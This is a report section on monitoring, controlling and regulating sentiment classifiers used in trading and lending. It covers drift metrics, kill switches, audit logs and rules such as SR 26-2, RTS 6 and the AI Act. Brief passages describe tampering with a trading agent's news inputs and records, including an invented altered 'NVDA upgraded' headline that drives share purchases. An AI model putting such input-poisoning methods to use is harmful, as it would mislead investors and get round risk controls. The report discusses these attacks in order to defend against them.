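JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

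where p and q are a word's shares in the old and new texts, m is their average, and the sums run over all words. It is zero for identical vocabularies and, according to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The PSI has no such upper limit, so the two scales are not comparable. Applied to the three label shares above, the divergence is only 0.012.

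Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*, used it on news about 110 large US companies. They compared four periods: late 2019, the start of the pandemic (January to 23 March 2020), the recovery (May and June 2020) and the interest-rate rises of early 2022. The largest divergence was between the start of the pandemic and the rate rises. The paper gives it as 0.24 in one place and 0.27 in another.

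The three models were trained to predict the next day's return from the news. The table shows each model's average squared error, so lower is better. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that works from word counts, and DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Period | LSTM | DistilBERT | Transformer with added word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| Start of the pandemic | 3.74 | 40.95 | 32.02 |
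| Recovery | 3.48 | 4.44 | 3.76 |
| Rate rises | 6.47 | 5.09 | 7.01 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that changes in language raise the error, and that they raise it more for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Their evidence is weak. They trained a new model on the first 60% of each period and tested it on the last 20%, so the table doesn't show how a model from 2019 would have done in 2020, which is what a firm needs to know. For the pandemic, the test period also roughly coincided with the crash of March 2020, when returns were far larger than in the weeks used for training. Larger returns alone would raise the error, whatever the wording of the news.

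They also propose four measures of how robust a model is:

- *Causal attribution* is the share of articles for which the forecast points the same way as the causes named in the article.
- *Perturbation sensitivity* is the change in the forecast when a word such as "growth" becomes "decline".
- *Semantic volatility* is the average distance between the numerical representations of consecutive articles.
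- *Logical consistency* is how far another language model, such as GPT-4, considers the forecast to follow from the article.

For Apple, volatility rose from 1.15 before the pandemic to 2.30 at its start, and consistency fell from 0.66 to 0.40. JPMorgan Chase showed the same pattern. The causal scores are unusable as published because they are shares, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the table for these two companies has values from −2.1 to 2.2.

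Their comparison of similar events is the most useful idea for a firm. Volatility among earnings stories was about 0.9 within a period and about 1.8 between periods. So some of the shift remained even when the type of event was the same, though the companies' circumstances had changed as well as the wording. A firm that compares earnings stories only with earlier earnings stories can at least avoid mistaking a busy reporting season for a change in language.

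Vocabulary checks can raise false alarms, because a classifier may handle a new topic well. They also miss cases where familiar words start to move prices differently, as can happen with jobs reports when the outlook for interest rates changes.

### A second model, human labels and returns

Running a second model on the same headlines gives an immediate warning whenever the two models disagree on a text. Some disagreement is normal, so the firm should measure the usual rate during validation and react when the rate rises above it. It should also keep the second model's version fixed, or an update to it will look like a problem with the first.

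Shared errors limit what this check can find. Suppose two classifiers are each 92% accurate, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The probability that both are wrong is

0.08² + 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.3%,

so more than half of the first classifier's errors would coincide with an error by the second. The correlation may be higher in practice. Wang and Saxena cite a study of prediction markets in which ten forecasting models were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

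Of these signals, only a hand-labelled sample measures accuracy directly. The firm draws headlines at random from the live feed, and the people who label them should not see the classifier's answer, because they may defer to it. With 500 headlines a month, a fall in accuracy from 92% to 88% would be statistically significant only a little more than half the time. About 65 of the 500 would be negative, and an error that affects one headline in 200 would appear two or three times. The firm can add extra headlines from the groups that matter most, as in validation, and relabel a few old ones to check that its labellers' standards have not changed.

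To detect when prices start to react differently to the same news, a firm has to track the information coefficient, which is the correlation between the classifier's scores and later returns. Human labels can't reveal this change. Zhang and Zhang recommend recalibrating sentiment systems periodically, but at the noise level of the OLIVIA test, a firm would need roughly 200 trading days to tell a coefficient of 0.02 from zero. Tracking the coefficient can therefore confirm that a strategy has stopped working, but it is too slow to protect the firm from a sudden fault.

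### Fixed versions and new tests

A firm that runs FinBERT on its own computers decides when the model changes, but with a hosted language model, the vendor may decide. Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update such models, so the version a firm validated may not be the one now running. The firm should request a named, dated version where the vendor offers one, and rescore its fixed set of headlines daily in case the model still changes. A buyer of ready-made scores can't keep the version from changing, but can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes.

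Every change to the model, prompt, news feed, filters or trading code should be tested, and some rules require this. The quickest test is to run the old and new versions on the same recent headlines and read every headline whose label changed.

Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 shows how much an untested change can cost, though it did not involve sentiment. According to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the trading firm accidentally reactivated an old test program while installing new software. The program made millions of mistaken trades, and Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

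### Limits, kill switches and fallbacks

Trading limits protect a firm from errors that its monitoring has not yet found. They have to be enforced outside the model, by ordinary code that checks each order, because a model that misclassifies the news may also estimate its own risk incorrectly. *TradeTrap*, by Ren and colleagues, reports that tampering with a trading agent's inputs and records pushed 99.98% of a portfolio into one position without triggering the usual safeguards.

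Wang and Saxena looked for controls that work independently of the language model in 15 published designs for trading agents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or a loss limit outside the model. None of it could send orders to a market either, so these are research prototypes and weak evidence of what trading firms use. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, position and loss limits enforced outside the model prevented crashes that the agents otherwise caused.

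A daily loss limit has to protect against large losses without causing too many false alarms. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a limit at two standard deviations below the average would stop a strategy that still works about six times a year, and one at three standard deviations about once in three years. Real returns have more extreme days, so both would trigger more often. Neither would catch a slow decline. A strategy that has lost its edge and loses 3 basis points a day to trading costs will lose about 7% a year without an unusual day. The firm also needs a limit on the total loss since the last peak.

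A kill switch stops orders regardless of the model's output. UK trading rules require one that immediately withdraws orders not yet carried out, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The trading firm still holds the shares it has already bought. Selling them all at once could push the price down further, so someone has to decide separately what to do with them.

Knight lost almost $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. When losses can grow this fast, a firm needs to decide in advance who may stop trading and what should trigger a stop. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) found unclear ownership of trade controls and inconsistent testing records at some firms.

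Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that a firm should be able to slow a system, restrict it, and have people review its decisions before resorting to a full stop. A fund could halve its order sizes when the label mix shifts, require a person's approval when accuracy in the labelled sample falls below the pass mark, and stop the system completely when losses reach the limit or the scores for the fixed headlines change.

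Switching off a classifier can cause problems, so the firm needs a fallback. A fund can stop opening new positions. A bank that monitors borrowers needs another source of warnings, because staff could mistake an empty warning list for a sign that there was no bad news. The bank could return to the previous validated version, use a word list with its own tested thresholds, or have staff read the news about its largest borrowers.

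### Do 72% of US banks lack these controls?

The figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks. Respondents chose one of four answers to the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of these respondents, 37.83% chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, about 72% in total. The rest chose compensation for customers or preparation for attacks.

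Respondents named the weakest of four areas, so the 72% figure does not show how many banks lack either control. A respondent could name the kill switch even if their bank has a working one, or name another area if it has none. If every bank were equally good at all four, any two answers would still get about half the votes. The 230 respondents are individuals, and several may work at the same bank.

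American Banker's article reports the survey question correctly, but its headline says that 72% of banks "lack" these controls, and Wang and Saxena repeat the headline's claim. Even the press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) says that the 34.35% reported having no kill-switch protocols in place, although the survey did not ask whether they had any. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, accurately reports that these were the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

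The survey covers all kinds of AI in banking, so it provides little evidence about sentiment classifiers. One more relevant question was which risk from outside vendors is hardest to manage. The most common answer, at 34.82%, was continued monitoring and drift detection.

### Linking each order to its text

After an incident, the firm needs a log to find out which text led to which order. Ren and colleagues checked whether studies of trading agents recorded five things: the inputs and their arrival times, the model's reasoning, its version and settings, the link between each order and the reason for it, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three.

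A classifier's log should record the text exactly as it arrived, its source and arrival time, the company the program matched it to, the model version and prompt, the score, the order, and any limit or person that changed the order. It should also include texts that led to no trade, because the firm needs them to find bad news that the classifier scored as neutral or the filters discarded.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the use of such a log with an invented case. On day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent that trades shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 starts a review. The reviewer uses the log to trace the loss back to the headline, which does not appear in the original news feed, and then to trace the headline forward to both purchases. The log also shows that a bond trade on day 4 did not depend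 on the headline.

The agent's records show 3,000 shares, but the broker's show 2,800 because the broker completed only part of the second order. The firm therefore has to compare its log with outside records. It also has to keep the log where neither the classifier nor the trading program can edit it.

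## Who is accountable, and which rules apply?

The firm that trades or lends on a classifier's scores is usually accountable for them, even if it bought the scores from a vendor. What the firm must do before using them depends on its business and its country and, for US banks, on how the classifier works. The main rules cover models, trading systems and investment advice in general, so firms have to work out how they apply to sentiment classifiers.

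### US banks

From 2011 to 2026, the main reference for US banks on model risk (the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used) was guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

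The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to state what a model is for, test it before use, have objective experts challenge it, compare its output with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share data or methods. For example, if a bank's trading desk and credit department both use FinBERT, both could misread "net loss fell".

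Most of the changes loosen the guidance. SR 11-7 told banks to review every model at least once a year, while the new text lets the timing depend on the model and its importance. The agencies expect the new text to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They state that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

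The new guidance does not apply to generative AI or to agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. The agencies explain in a footnote that these technologies are new and changing quickly, but they do not define generative AI. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

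The table applies this wording to several kinds of classifier. It is an interpretation, not a ruling by the agencies.

| Classifier | Does the guidance apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word list that only counts words | Probably not | Counting is simple arithmetic |
| Word counts fed into a statistical model of loan defaults | Yes, to the default model | The counts are part of its input data |
| FinBERT | Apparently yes | It estimates probabilities and does not generate text |
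| Decision model that returns only probabilities | Unclear | It generates no text, but may be built from a model that does |
| Prompted language model | No | It generates its answer as text |
| Program that sends easy headlines to FinBERT and hard ones to a language model | Partly | Only FinBERT's part seems to be covered |

A bank that replaced FinBERT with a prompted language model would therefore move outside the guidance, even though the task, the headlines and the cost of a mistake stayed the same. This is odd, because the prompted model needs more checks in some respects, as its answers and versions can change. The practical effect is smaller than it looks, because banks can depart from the guidance even for FinBERT, and the agencies expect them to choose suitable controls for any tool it leaves out.

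According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consulting firm's commentary, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not seem to have published it by early December.

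In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that fills some of the gap. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those that banks use for risk management and market activities. The OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", its new name for artificial intelligence in general. Examiners may rate a system's risk by what could go wrong, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people supervise it, instead of by how sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By this standard, a program that places orders using a sentiment word list needs more scrutiny than a language model that e-mails summaries to analysts.

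The framework creates no enforceable standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it indicates what examiners may ask. For a prompted classifier, they could ask who owns it, what the bank permits it to do, how the bank tests it after a change, and how staff would suspend it.

Other examiners are asking similar questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

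### Trading firms in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has special rules for algorithmic trading. A binding regulation known as RTS 6 sets out the details. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published on 26 February 2026, explains how national regulators should interpret these rules, but it is not binding.

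Whether the rules apply to a sentiment score depends on what happens after the score. Suppose a classifier gives bad news about Norvale a score of −0.8:

- The score appears in an e-mail, and a trader decides to sell and places the order by hand. This is not algorithmic trading, because the program has only told the trader about an opportunity.
- A program uses the score to propose selling 30,000 shares, and a trader approves the order. This is algorithmic trading, because the program chose the quantity. The approval does not change that.
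- A program sends the order without asking anyone. This is also algorithmic trading.

The case is less clear when a trader decides to sell but uses a program to split the order into smaller ones. That program brings the trade under the rules. ESMA also lists signals that influence algorithmic decisions but are not involved in execution, so a firm would be wise to document the classifier too.

The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many asset managers trade through brokers and have no direct connection to an exchange, while the rules mostly concern orders sent to trading venues. ESMA considers the firm that executes the orders responsible in such cases, but CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice.

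Firms that fall under the rules must test their algorithms before using them and again after every material change. ESMA counts any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance, and lists examples. For a strategy based on sentiment, they could look like this:

| Type of change in ESMA's list | Example for a sentiment strategy |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | Buying at a score of 0.6 instead of 0.7 |
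| Scope | Using the classifier for German shares as well as French ones |
| Risk controls | Doubling the largest permitted order |
| External dependencies | Switching to another news feed or score vendor |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining the classifier on this year's headlines |

A new prompt is not on ESMA's list, but it can change many labels, so it probably counts as well.

ESMA also warns that small changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested. Suppose a fund adjusts its classifier every month, and each adjustment changes the labels of 1% of headlines. After a year, up to 12% of labels could differ from those of the last fully tested version. To notice this, the fund would have to compare each new version with that one, not just with the previous month's.

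Hosted language models make these duties harder to meet. Article 11 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires a person chosen by senior management to review a material change before it takes effect. A firm cannot do this if its provider updates the model without notice, so it needs a fixed model version or advance warning to comply.

The firm must also assess its own trading systems every year. The risk management function leads the assessment, internal audit (if the firm has one) reviews it, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, and wants national regulators to check how the assessment deals with AI. Compliance staff must understand in general terms how the algorithms work, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to explain how AI affects trading decisions. CMS doubts that many AI tools are explainable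 in this sense. For a network like FinBERT, a firm can probably show only how the labels change when the text changes.

RTS 6 also requires limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages. Some of these must be hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. According to another law firm's summary, Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA expects firms to consider whether their trading signals come from technology that can give different answers to the same input, and what risks generative AI adds. A firm that trades on a prompted model therefore has a reason to set tighter limits than one that uses a word list.

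A firm that buys its software from a supplier keeps all of these duties. ESMA states that the investment firm remains fully and solely responsible when it uses a third party's algorithm. The firm should have access to the supplier's test documents and records, and should be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for AI used in trading. It places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and ESMA confirms that these do not currently include AI for algorithmic trading, though the list is open to review every year. Systems that interact directly with people can have transparency duties, which would apply to an investment chatbot but not to a headline classifier.

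The Act does, however, treat assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. A bank that uses sentiment scores to monitor news about corporate borrowers would normally fall outside this category, but one that used such scores to decide on a loan to a self-employed person might fall within it.

### US funds and advisers

The SEC has no rule on how a fund must test its models. It relies on general duties under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Advisers must act in their clients' interest, must not mislead them, and must have written policies to prevent violations. Two cases, neither concerning sentiment, show how the SEC applies these duties to faulty models.

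In 2011, the SEC charged three companies in the AXA Rosenberg group, which managed money with a quantitative model. According to the SEC, a coding error had disabled one of the model's main components for managing risk. Senior managers learned of the error in June 2009, but a senior official told staff to keep quiet about it and delayed the fix. Clients heard about it only in April 2010. The companies paid clients $217 million for their losses and also paid a $25 million penalty.

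Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, settled a case with the SEC in January 2025. Staff knew by March 2019 that employees could change important model settings without proper controls, but the firm did not fix this until August 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost out and paid $90 million in penalties, which also covered a violation of the SEC's whistleblower rule.

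The SEC charged both firms because people knew of a problem and hid it or left it unfixed, not simply because a model was wrong. A fund whose classifier misreads falling losses has probably not broken any duty if it tested the classifier reasonably and corrected the error once it found out. If staff reported the error and nobody acted for four years, the fund would be in a similar position to Two Sigma.

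In 2024, the SEC fined the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. A fund that advertises a sentiment model it does not use would risk a similar penalty.

Brokers have more specific duties. Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above set limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. In 2013, Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle charges under this rule over its 2012 trading failure. The rule applies regardless of what produced an order, so it would cover one that came from a misread headline.

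In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology they use with investors. A typical concern was an app that encouraged customers to trade more because the broker earned more when they did. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have required anyone to measure a classifier's accuracy.

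### The UK, Singapore and IOSCO

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) version of *Article 4 IT outsourcing and procurement* holds an investment firm "fully responsible" when it outsources or buys software for algorithmic trading, and requires it to know enough about that software to comply. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. ESMA's briefing does not apply in the UK, but CMS and Macfarlanes suggest that UK firms may find it useful because the underlying rules are similar.

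The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied its model risk principles to larger UK banks since May 2024. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output. A prompted language model that returns the word "negative" can therefore count as a model under the UK principles, while the US agencies leave it out of their guidance.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. The effort required would depend on the risk of each use. The proposal would therefore not distinguish between FinBERT and a prompted model as the US guidance does.

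IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published guidance on AI for brokers and asset managers in 2021. In it, IOSCO asks regulators to consider requiring firms to name senior managers responsible for AI, test and monitor their algorithms, control the quality of their data and manage their dependence on suppliers. The guidance binds firms only where national regulators adopt it.

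### One misread headline, from publisher to client

Suppose a news agency sends out the correct headline "Norvale's net loss fell to 3 million from 8 million." A vendor scores it with a language model rented from a model provider, and the score is wrongly negative. A fund manager who subscribes to the scores shorts $600,000 of Norvale shares for a pension fund. The price rises by 1%, so the pension fund loses $6,000. At that rate, 200 such mistakes in a year would cost $1.2 million.

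| Link | Part in the error | Who could make a claim or take action |
|---|---|---|
| News agency | None, because the headline was correct | Nobody |
| Model provider | Its model misread the headline | The vendor, under their contract |
| Score vendor | It sold the wrong score | The fund manager, under their contract |
| Fund manager | It traded on the score | The regulator and the pension fund |
| Pension fund | It chose the manager | Its members, if it chose carelessly |

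The contracts usually limit what each party can recover. Suppliers of data and software commonly provide their service "as is", without promising that it is accurate, and cap damages, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. If the fund manager pays the vendor $150,000 a year under such a contract, it could recover at most an eighth of the $1.2 million. Recovering even that much would be difficult, since the vendor never promised that the scores were accurate. The vendor would have the same problem recovering money from the model provider.

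A fund manager that downloads a free model and scores headlines itself has nobody to claim against if the scores are wrong. Many free models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes warranties and nearly all liability.

Whether the pension fund can recover its loss depends on how the manager behaved. A manager does not guarantee returns, and management contracts often limit its liability to serious negligence or misconduct. However, US law does not let an adviser waive its whole duty to a client, and regulators can act whatever the contract with the vendor says. The pension fund's case would be much stronger if it could show that the manager knew about the error or never tested the scores. Without such evidence, the fund would probably bear the loss.

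After the Emulex hoax, investors sued Internet Wire and the news agency Bloomberg, which had repeated the false press release. A federal court in New York dismissed the claims in 2001 because the investors had not given enough reason to infer an intent to deceive. It is therefore hard to hold a careless but honest publisher liable for securities fraud in the United States.

Insurance may not fill the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard policies' cover for generative AI, and a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure covers all industries and starts from a very low base, so it does not show how often anyone sues over trading signals.

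A fund manager is better protected if its contract entitles it to information as well as compensation. Besides the notice of changes and archived scores mentioned earlier, it can ask for the vendor's test results. This information reduces the number of wrong trades, while a higher cap on damages helps only after a loss. In similar advice to banks, the US bank agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but still expect the bank to understand how the product works and check its results. A small fund may not have enough bargaining power to get either the information or the higher cap from a large model provider.

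US rules on vendors may change because the banking agencies have proposed new guidance on risks from third parties. On 13 November, the agencies announced that the public would have more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### Should there be rules specific to AI?

Opponents argue that the existing tools are good enough. Harker (2026) makes this case for bank examiners in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. The Consumer Bankers Association, in its *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), called the 2011 model-risk guidance an effective foundation even for AI, though it wanted the agencies to clarify the guidance. Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but the argument has merit for sentiment classifiers. A wrong score does the same damage whether it comes from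 a word list, FinBERT or a prompted model, so a rule based on how the score is used covers all three.

Rules that depend on the type of technology also create arbitrary boundaries and become outdated. The US guidance, for example, exempts generative AI. If a rule applied only to generative AI, a firm could avoid it by using FinBERT. CMS adds that classing trading models as high-risk could make the EU's financial markets less competitive and less innovative.

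Supporters reply that general rules leave too much to the firms. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move the opposite way. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, argues that banks must manage the risks of generative AI whether or not the guidance covers it. That is correct, but banks have little official advice on how much risk management is enough.

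Older guidance assumes that a bank can find out how a model was built and that the model stays the same until the bank changes it, but neither is certain for a hosted language model. A firm can be fully responsible for a model under RTS 6 and still be unable to find out what it was trained on. The AI Act helps a little by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is unlikely to show whether a particular set of test sentences was included.

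Rules for individual firms also cannot prevent many firms from making the same mistake at once, as in the simulated crashes described earlier. Citing six people familiar with the matter, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

For sentiment classifiers, the case is stronger for general rules based on use, with a few added duties for model suppliers. Most of the errors that cost traders money also occur in older classifiers, and firms can find them with ordinary tests. But on their own, firms often can't get notice of model changes, information about training data, or a stable version to test. A narrow rule could require suppliers to provide these without restricting which kind of model a firm may use.

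### Questions an outsider should ask

Assurance is evidence that lets someone other than the builder judge whether a system does what its owner claims. An investor, auditor or regulator can learn a lot about a sentiment classifier by asking five questions. The table gives an example of a useful answer to each and shows whether a rule requires firms to have an answer. The EU and UK column applies only to firms whose scores feed algorithmic orders.

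| Question | Example of a useful answer | EU and UK (RTS 6) | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score measure? | "The chance that the share beats the market over three days" | No specific requirement | Recommends a clear statement of purpose |
| Whose labels did you test it on? | "Those of two analysts, who separately labelled 1,000 headlines from our own feed" | No specific requirement | Recommends checking that the data are good and relevant |
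| Which period did the test cover? | "March to May 2026, after the model's release" | No specific requirement | Suggests testing on a different period |
| When do you retest it? | "Every quarter, and before any change to the model, prompt or news feed" | Required after material changes, with a yearly self-assessment | Recommended, but the bank chooses the timing |
| Who can stop it? | "The risk team, without asking the traders or the vendor" | Firms must be able to cancel all open orders at once | Recommends procedures for dealing with problems |

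RTS 6 therefore requires firms to answer only the last two questions. Its tests are mainly meant to prevent disorderly markets and abusive trading. A classifier that misreads one headline in ten but sends small, orderly orders could pass them while steadily losing clients' money. US bank guidance addresses accuracy more directly, but it isn't binding and doesn't cover prompted models. US advisers have no specific duty to answer any of the five questions, though whatever they tell clients must be true.

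Where a rule does require an answer, the firm usually gives it to its regulator, not its clients. A pension fund that wants to see the evidence has to ask for it before hiring a manager. It can also write the answers into the contract and require the manager to report any changes. If the manager then switches to an untested model without telling the fund, the fund can claim for breach of contract without having to prove negligence.
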